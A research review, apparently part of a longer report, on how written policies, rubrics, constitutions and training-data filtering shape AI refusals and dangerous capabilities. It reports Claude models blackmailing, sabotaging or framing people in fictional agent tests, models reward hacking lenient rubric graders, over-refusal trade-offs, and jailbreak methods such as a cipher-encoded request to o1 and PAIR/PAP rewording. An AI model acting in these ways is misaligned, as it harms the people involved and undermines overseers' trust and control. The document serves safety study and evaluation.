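The human annotators often relied on intuition instead of the document. For example, the rules on non-violent crime explicitly cover piracy, but three of the four annotators didn't flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film. There were about 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda argue that a person can't keep such a detailed standard in mind while labelling. They didn't give the annotators a short definition for comparison, so it is unclear whether the long documents made people more consistent.

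More detail doesn't guarantee better coverage. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65% of the requests that the annotators considered harassment. Many of the missed requests were for invented smears against named politicians. A series of small patches raised the document's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, but it still missed 48% of the harassment requests.

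The hate speech document covered the glorification of hate but didn't mention genocide denial, and only one annotator in four flagged a request for an article playing down the Armenian genocide. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that disagreement between models may not be enough to find rare cases like this. If all the models make the same assumption about something the document omits, they will agree, and nobody will review the case.

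Their experiments didn't cover technical hazards, where the difficulty may be less about interpreting rules than about understanding the science.

### Grading answers for harm

Labelling standards are mostly for deciding whether something belongs to a category. A rubric can also measure how much harmful detail an answer contains. Anthropic used one this way to decide whether people had broken its Constitutional Classifiers.

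Sharma and colleagues had a language model, rather than an expert, write those rubrics. A model without refusal training first answered each target question, and the language model then listed the key information that these answers tended to contain. A grader model gave each attempted jailbreak points for each listed item it included. An attempt succeeded on a question if it scored at least half the average score of the model without refusal training.

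This judges harm by what the unguarded model produces. An answer could earn points for an error that the model often repeated, but not for a dangerous detail that it hadn't learned.

Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine earned at least half marks on more than six of the ten questions, but none answered more than five in the full detail of an unguarded answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. Some answers earned points for their length, and others responded to questions that had become closer to ordinary science. Participants had an incentive to do this because their payment depended on the rubric scores and they could resubmit after learning which answers had passed.

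The team later ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safeguards, and about 16% of the attempts succeeded. They suggest the rate was so low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the rate only to about 14%, while the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

These flaws mostly exaggerated the participants' success, so they don't weaken the finding that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But Sharma and colleagues also say the rubrics had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, which could cause errors in both directions. In their later tests on chemistry, they added a check that the answer addressed the original question. Cunningham and colleagues still used rubric scores to define a serious weakness when they tested the 2026 version of the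 system.

Experts find harm difficult to grade too. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral researchers rate models' answers to 173 dangerous science questions. Each answer took nearly an hour and a half. The three raters agreed only moderately when they gave a single score for harmfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.568 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much more closely on two narrower questions, how practicable the answer was (0.811) and how much it added to what is publicly available (0.768).

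The team attribute the difference to how experts weigh the two. One expert may worry more about detailed instructions for something minor, and another about a vague account of something catastrophic. Their own formula fixes the weights:

harm = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it didn't. *E* and *N* are the two ratings of the answer, each from 1 to 4. *N* also accounts for the difficulty of combining scattered public facts. Khlaaf's objection leaves out help with combining them.

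To estimate *E* automatically, a language model with access to search writes a ten-point checklist from the question alone. An answer that fails any essential point gets a low rating. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, agreement with the experts was 0.764 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.548 when the same model gave a rating directly. The checklist may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also rechecks weak points and has a second model review the result.

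A new checklist for each question should adapt to new topics better than a fixed one. But for seven of its twelve disciplines, including biology and chemistry, *SciHazard* builds its questions from substances on official control lists, so it doesn't test the method on unlisted hazards.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Expert-written rubrics for dangerous biology exist. OpenAI wrote one set, along with the questions, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It had a language model grade the answers, compared the grades with a biosecurity expert's judgements, and adjusted the rubric in response. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists another 70 rubric-graded questions on biology that only a few experts know. These rubrics measure what a model can do, and OpenAI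 doesn't describe using them to remove knowledge.

No public study seems to have compared expert-written rubrics with model-written ones in biological or chemical safety. The closest evidence comes from general safety. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and asked a judge model to pick the answer in each pair that people preferred. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers.

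On the safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash was right 25.3% of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 91.3% with the human one. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 31.3% and 95.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' own rubrics tended to favour the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the human rubrics explicitly requiring refusal where appropriate. In another example, a user asks for a program that can't be written as specified. The human rubric rewards admitting this, while the model's rubric penalises it by checking for features of the finished program.

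The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better. Only about 80 pairs concerned safety. People also supplied the correct answers, which gives human rubrics an advantage. Still, generating more rubrics or repeatedly refining them hardly helped the models, so mistakes on the first attempt don't fully explain the gap.

In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by a model lacked the clinically grounded criteria in human ones. Showing the model examples of human rubrics made its own more similar to them. Randomly chosen examples gave a modest improvement, and examples for similar questions gave a larger one. Someone who wants a written description may therefore still need expert examples to get a good one.

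However, a rubric's similarity to an expert's is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited answers until they satisfied a model's rubric, then graded them again with an expert's. The expert scores hardly rose, and with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B they didn't rise at all, even though those rubrics overlapped moderately with the experts' and gave correlated scores. Making answers worse by one rubric did tend to lower their scores on the other. A model's rubric may therefore be good enough for spotting bad answers but a poor target for improving them.

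### Training on a rubric

That matters when developers use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward for an answer was

reward = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of point *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if a grader model thinks the answer meets that point and 0 if not.

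They checked the grader against a panel of three stronger models. With a weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited points in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. The weak grader would, for instance, give credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement or for mentioning the right topic in general terms. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

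Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. Even with the strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every weight in these rubrics was positive, so an answer could gain points for including more but not lose any for being wrong or rambling. Participants in Anthropic's red-teaming had found the same weakness by hand.

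*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. It also describes a method that drops some criteria at random at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing.

Rubrics can still be useful for safety training. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used 2,353 tasks, each with its own rubric written by GPT-5.1, to train models that act through software tools. The rubrics covered the choice of tools, the inputs to them, the final response and helpfulness. Rubric training reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk on four public safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for training with a simpler reward. It also lowered the model's score for ordinary tool use from 83.7% to 79.5%. The safety advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-14B, where average risk was 24.8% with rubrics and 26.4% with the simpler reward.

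A program could check nearly all the RUBAS criteria, such as whether the model had used a forbidden tool. This probably left less room for the generous grading that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. Dangerous scientific knowledge is harder to check with a program. PURGE, the unlearning method that rewards answers for avoiding 50 terms, automates the check only by reducing the rubric to a word list.

No public study seems to have tested an expert-written rubric on hazards it leaves out. Testing the nuclear classifier this way would require prompts about concerns missing from the NNSA's indicators, probably written by experts who hadn't helped write those indicators.

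## Refusals learned from examples and from written policies

Developers used the constitutions and expert indicators described so far to build classifiers that screen a model's conversations. Refusal training uses a specification to teach the model itself which requests to turn down. At first, only human annotators read the specification. Later, other models applied it to produce training data, and since late 2024 some models have learned the text itself.

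### Methods from before 2025

In the oldest form of refusal training, people write example refusals or choose the best of several answers to a request. Developers fine-tune the model on the written refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use people's choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

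The examples a model learns from usually start from a description. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) points out that before annotators can label anything, researchers have to write rules specific enough for different people to reach the same judgement. The model never sees these rules and has to infer them from the labelled answers.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harm with a model's own judgements, based on a short list of principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developers train a reward model on these choices. One aim was to save developers the time of collecting new human labels whenever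 they changed their objective. Another was to have the model explain its objections to a request instead of answering evasively.

Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, turn a written policy into a score. The developers break the policy into small statements that are true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains judgemental language. In a simplified example, the model should refuse a request outright. A short apology with a statement that it can't help ranks highest, at 7. Each undesirable feature costs a point, and an answer with forbidden content gets 1. The developers fit weights that reproduce such rankings and add the result to a separate score for helpfulness:

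total reward = helpfulness score + Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is a grader model's estimate that statement *i* is true, and *w*ᵢ is the statement's weight. The reward resembles the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, except that an answer can also lose points.

In all these methods, the model trains on labels or scores that somebody else derived from the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this is inefficient and leaves the model with a poor sense of where the boundaries are, since it has to reconstruct the rules from their results. OpenAI's alternative was to teach the model the policy text. It works with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and has four steps:

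1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They sort safety-related requests into categories and put the policy for that category in the prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A reward model that can see the policy filters out poor results. The developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest. Because the reasoning still refers to the policy, the model has to learn what the policy contains.
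4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers.

No person has to write or label the answers. The model still learns the description from examples, but these now show how to apply a rule as well as the result. The examples can cover only the categories for which OpenAI has written a policy.

### One principle or many

Developers who train a model to apply written principles have to decide how much to write. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest dialogue models they tested generalised from it, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal reasoning,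 the model trained on the general principle was also better at detecting harm than one trained with RLHF.

This is early evidence that a description can affect a model's behavior well beyond the cases it names, at least in large models. But Kundu and colleagues found that longer constitutions still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm, and concluded that both short and long ones are useful.

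A general principle also leaves much of the decision to the model's pretraining. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives, and developers can't easily tell which ones before release. Technical hazards add a further difficulty, because a model can apply the principle only to dangers it recognises. A model trained to protect bees may still recommend a garden spray if it doesn't know that the spray kills them. A specific rule against the spray would prevent this, but only if the people writing the rules had thought to include it.

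### Policy text against example refusals

Refusals learned from examples have often failed when a user reworded the request. OpenAI attributes these failures partly to models having to infer the rules from examples and partly to models having to answer immediately. A model that reasons first can work out what the user wants and check that against the written policy.

The announcement of deliberative alignment gives an example from o1, an early model trained with this method. A user asked in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request and recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and it then refused. A policy doesn't need to mention ciphers for this to work, because it applies to what the user asks for, however it is worded.

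OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests, one of harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks and one of harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse. No other model matched o1's combination of resisting the jailbreaks and answering the harmless questions. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to situations unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no figures for this.

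The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text, because o1 also differed from the other models in its ability to reason at length. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the test used jailbreaks designed for models without this training. New ones aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, made a more controlled comparison with two small open models: Llama 3 8B, which answers directly, and Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model. They fine-tuned copies of each on the same 500 hazardous requests, using three different sets of answers. The first set contained only a stock apology. The second contained reasoning that cited a detailed policy inspired by OpenAI's published material. The third contained reasoning based on a very short policy and illustrative cases. They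 then tested the models on a public set of harmful requests reworded by two automatic methods, PAIR and PAP.

| Reworded harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Stock refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from a detailed policy | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
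| Reasoning from a short policy and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Models trained on stock refusals resisted reworded harmful requests better than models trained with the detailed policy in every column, and better than those trained with the short policy and cases in three of the four. They also refused many more harmless requests, because all 500 training requests were hazardous and the stock refusals gave no indication of when to help. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more disguised requests, which could explain why these results seem to contradict OpenAI's argument. Training on either kind of reasoning reduced helpfulness much less, and the short policy with cases did better than the detailed policy on both harmful and harmless requests.

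OpenAI's method may work better on larger models. Jin and colleagues point out that open models usually lack the reasoning ability of OpenAI's, and their comparison left out the final round of reinforcement learning. They then developed their own method, CADA, which uses reinforcement learning and gives the model cases instead of a long policy. It rewards the model for refusing hazardous requests and for the quality of its reasoning. They report that CADA improved safety and reduced wrongful refusals.

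### Hazards the policy doesn't list

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues left the models unchanged and put the policy in the prompt. With the detailed policy, which covered twelve categories of hazard, PAIR's success rate fell from 84.0% to 55.8% on Deepthought but rose from 44.4% to 78.3% on Llama 3 8B. The short policy with cases gave lower rates than the detailed one on both models, at 48.4% on Deepthought and 72.2% on Llama 3 8B.

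They blame the detailed policy for focusing the models on the categories it listed, so that the models neglected other hazards. The policy also made the models less helpful. They suggest that the models were reacting to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

This is one of the few published findings that bear directly on unlisted content, and it suggests that a longer list can make coverage worse. The explanation is less well supported than the difference in scores because it is based on samples of the models' reasoning. Confirming the explanation would require separate scores for listed and unlisted hazards.

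The experiment also can't show that the cases made the difference. The short policy included an instruction to reflect on social norms and applicable law, which covers far more than twelve categories. Its advantage may come from the general principle, from the cases, or from being easier for a small model to follow. Testing the short policy without cases would help to separate these explanations.

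*STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of deliberative alignment. It uses written policies for eight categories of hazard, based partly on usage policies from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted requests into these categories, producing 41,000 combinations of a request, a category and its policy. The final training set had only about 1,000 examples.

BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project that extended this training to other languages in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Translating the users' requests wasn't enough to carry the safety training over, because it also mattered whether the reasoning in the training examples was translated. At this size, at least, a model that has learned to apply a policy in English may not apply it well in another language.

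Example refusals have also worked poorly across languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* fine-tuned several models on the refusals of a stronger one. On a multilingual test, jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all of them, by up to 16.6 percentage points. In languages missing from the training data, results varied by model. Removing the more nuanced refusals, which dealt with borderline cases, reduced the loss of safety and sometimes reversed it.

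That is surprising, because examples near the boundary had helped Anthropic's classifiers. But a classifier only has to learn a label, while a model that imitates nuanced refusals also learns to discuss the request, and may learn this more readily than the judgement behind the refusals.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether examples work better when they include reasons, though it studies misconduct by AI agents rather than dangerous knowledge. In the tests, Claude works on its own in a fictional situation where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

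The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which Claude behaved well. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged Claude to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The best version of this dataset lowered misconduct to about 3%. The situations and the correct behaviour were the same as before, so the added discussion of ethics and values probably accounts for most of the improvement. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results.

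With about 85 million tokens of such data, misconduct fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude never acts on its own in these conversations, but training on them still reduced misconduct in situations where it did. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader test of misconduct.

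Training on situations close to the test generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

The advice conversations came from Claude's constitution, which describes the model's intended values and character. It is separate from the lists of weapons topics used to train Anthropic's classifiers. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic presents the current version as a thorough explanation of its intentions and the reasons for them. Claude wrote dilemmas based on sections of the constitution, drafted answers, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit. Without the rewriting, the trained model's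 misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, but the constitution's description evidently contributed a great deal, even though the model trained only on the resulting conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the constitution more directly, using synthetic documents about it and stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat, but the team warns that a model may learn to recite a constitution without adopting its values.

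Some researchers think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. For an AI agent in a dramatic dilemma, that includes a lot of science fiction. If the same is true of dangerous science, a model asked about a hazard its safety training didn't cover may fall back on ordinary technical writing, which mostly just gives the answer. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on hazardous knowledge, which would train one model on refusals alone and another on the reasons for them, then test both on topics missing from their training.

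### Judging the answer given

Refusal training usually sorts requests into those a model should answer and those it should decline. This works badly when the same question could come from a locksmith or a burglar, because the model has to guess who is asking. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes an alternative that evaluates the answer instead of the user's presumed intention.

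Training begins with reasoning about written policies, as in deliberative alignment. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to how severe the harm would be, and rewards answers that help the user directly or point them towards something safe. The model can therefore explain how locks work in general without giving instructions for opening a particular one.

OpenAI compared this new method with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which uses the method, with the earlier o3. On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, the new method made answers safer. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were considerably more helpful. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differed in many other ways.

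The change makes the specification easier to write because it describes the model's answers instead of users' requests. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways and hide their purpose, but dangerous instructions are dangerous whoever asked for them. The output classifier in Constitutional Classifiers had the same advantage.

The method also requires a judgement of severity. Raters in *SciHazard* disagreed over harm, which suggests that severity is hard to specify. An omission in the policy could do more damage with this method. If the policy doesn't mention a hazard and the grader doesn't recognise it, a detailed answer receives no safety penalty and is rewarded for being helpful, so training would encourage the model to give it.

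### Precise rules and general values

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. It contains hard rules that users and developers can't override, defaults that they can change, and short examples of good and bad answers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI defends this amount of detail against the view that a capable model could work everything out from an instruction to be helpful and safe.

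OpenAI's main argument for written rules is that intelligence doesn't settle questions of value. People disagree about which content a model should refuse to provide, and if the only rule is to be helpful and safe, they have no text to argue over and the decision is left to the model. With published rules, users can tell whether a surprising refusal is a mistake or a policy, and evaluators know what to test. Rules also help because a model rarely has information about who its user is or what other safeguards exist. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

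It accepts that some rules only make up for a model's limitations and become unnecessary as models improve. For example, the Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this without the instruction.

*SpecAlign* (2026) offers some experimental support for detailed rules. It breaks a long specification into individual rules, then has several models generate difficult examples near the boundaries of those rules, each with a better and a worse answer. Training on these examples improved compliance across several models and specifications without making the models overcautious. Jin and colleagues had found that a detailed policy made models less helpful, so it may matter how developers turn the rules into training data. But compliance measures how well a model follows the rules it has, and provides little evidence about hazards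 those rules omit.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did this because models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. This is the problem of unlisted content, applied to behaviour in general. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

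The change is smaller for dangerous knowledge than it sounds. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm still includes respecting firm safety boundaries. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" principles unchanged. Mowshowitz still considers the spec a set of rules for action, unlike Claude's constitution, which emphasises character.

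Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had said that good examples should usually involve a hard request near an important boundary. If he is right, the revision requires more judgement but gives less help in exercising it than it could.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons for such gaps, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It said deliberative alignment helps with this but doesn't solve it.

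OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, and it leaves out many of the distinctions in the company's internal policies. Outsiders can read that a model should refuse to help someone build a bomb, but not exactly which biology or chemistry requests it should refuse, or which topics its refusal training covers.

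## Released models with a named category of data left out

Refusal training does little to protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain a copy to comply. Developers of several such models have instead left a named category of data out of training: viral genomes, viral proteins, material on hacking, or text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. How well this has kept the related capability out of the models has depended a lot on the category.

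### A catalogue as the specification

Biological sequence models learn from strings of letters that stand for the units of DNA or protein. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, was trained on genomes from across the tree of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi). The company EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its protein model ESM3-open.

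Somebody has to judge whether a web page deals with a dangerous subject, but public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can therefore describe the category in a few words and look up its members, which should avoid most of the labelling errors that affected the text filters. But a sequence's origin does not show whether it is dangerous. Many viral proteins are presumably useless to an attacker, while a rule that excludes viruses would leave in a dangerous protein from a bacterium. Evo 2's rule also leaves in the viruses that infect bacteria, since bacteria have no nuclei.

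According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's sensitive abilities by training it further on viral genomes, but this doesn't show how much the exclusion had weakened those abilities, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

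### Protein models at five sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained from scratch for the study, with and without viral proteins. The models range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. They use the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models that learn by predicting hidden parts of a sequence.

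They compared four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus close relatives of those proteins in other organisms

The first three filters are descriptions that can be applied by searching a database. The last one also specifies by example, using the viral proteins to find similar ones that the database doesn't label as viral. Even with a catalogue, the researchers needed taxonomic rules and some manual corrections to decide what belonged in each group.

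They tested the models on predicting hidden parts of proteins, ranking mutations by their effects, and working out which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering hurt the larger models more. On mutations in viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the two rises were 0.232 and 0.231.

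So the larger models made up for the missing data only in part, if at all, by generalising from the proteins in their training data. The same pattern appeared in the folding test, where the largest model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on the others.

The effect varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. A single family accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models had learned this family best, so filtering could reduce performance on it the most. ESM-2 models are worse at viral proteins than other protein models, and a better design might show a larger effect across more families. Longer training probably would too, since the gap was still growing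 when training stopped.

### What the catalogue missed, the model learned

When a filter removed data on only some viruses, the model performed worse mainly on the families removed. This is one of the clearest published results on unlisted content, and it is unfavorable for the developer, because a model will probably learn any family missing from the list about as well as it would have without a filter.

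In the models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest (4.8% of the collection instead of 0.11%), but it raised the average loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Most of the measurable effect came from viruses that infect humans, which every filter excluded. The wider filters barely changed performance on non-viral proteins, so a developer who is unsure where the hazard ends has little reason to choose the narrow version, at least with this kind of model.

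Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. Larger models needed more computing, but it cost less than $80 even for the largest.

That sounds much worse than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. But the researchers note that a retraining run of that length would cost under $100 if a suitable set of documents were already available. Counting steps exaggerates the difference between the two safeguards. Money isn't much of a barrier in either case, and access to the right data matters more. Most viral sequences are public, whereas assembling a good collection of hazardous text takes expert work.

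The researchers also tested whether permitted data could restore the ability. They gave the largest models extra training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and ended 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from about 0.116 to 0.091. On a separate group of viral tests, the extra training closed 33% of the original gap.

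Permitted data therefore restored part of the ability, but a lasting disadvantage remained. Some of what determines a mutation's effect is common to all proteins, so a model can learn it from any family. Learning the rest seems to require training on the family in question. The researchers find this encouraging for controls on data access, which would be pointless if a model could work out one family from the others. However, they measured prediction, and nobody has a way to convert a drop in these scores into a reduction in biological risk. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

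### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its security data

Hacking has no such catalogue. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data before making the weights public. It kept general programming data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The model could meet that goal and still be very good at hacking, as long as closed models were better.

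*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It therefore removed security-related data from both stages.

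*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Maier and Constantin, 2026) does not report how the company identified the material. It might have used a word list, a classifier or the labels already attached to its training tasks. The article also does not report how much material the company removed, or how it treated documents that describe a flaw while explaining how to fix it.

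Unlike most developers, Moonshot published a comparison between the released model and a version trained without those cuts to the training data. In the test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, and a task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
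| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version without the cuts gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released version gained 47.7. About 83% of the improvement therefore remained even though Moonshot had removed the data it thought responsible. The cuts look somewhat more effective when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% without them to 19% with them.

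These percentages may rest on very few tasks. All four exactly match scores of 7, 17, 18 and 19 on a test of 21 tasks. A multiple of 21 would also fit, but if the test had 21 tasks, the removal made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the removal could be anything from nothing to a drop of about 30 points. The rise from K3 to the released model is too large to dismiss as luck.

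Independent tests also suggest that the released model, K3.1 Pro, is good at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, assessed the older K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3.1 Pro did far better against its rivals. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are practice environments for long attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed the hardest range.

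AISI had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at offensive cyber tasks, and it found that the gap had broadly held. If the cuts had greatly weakened K3.1 Pro, it might have fallen further behind. But AISI didn't test the version without the cuts, so it can't say how that model would have compared. The result is at least compatible with Moonshot's stated aim, because Mythos 5 had been out for several months.

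### Why the skill survived

A likely explanation is that general programming teaches much of what the security data would have taught. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, write a program and fix it when it fails. Ordinary software work trains all these abilities. This is an inference from the scores, and Moonshot hasn't published an experiment that tests it.

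At least three other explanations fit the same numbers. Moonshot may have missed a lot of security material, especially if it was scattered through programming discussions. The model may also have started with extensive hacking knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. If Moonshot cut security data only from the later stages, as Maier's account implies, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining, and the extra training may have made it better at using that knowledge. The comparison with K3 also mixes the effect of more training with the effect of less security data.

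The last possibility is that a model can find a flaw it never learned about because the test provides the source code and a short hint. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could similarly use facts supplied in the prompt.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count the security material left in the data and train a model from scratch without that material. My guess is that general skill explains a good deal, because the same extra training improved the model at so many other tasks.

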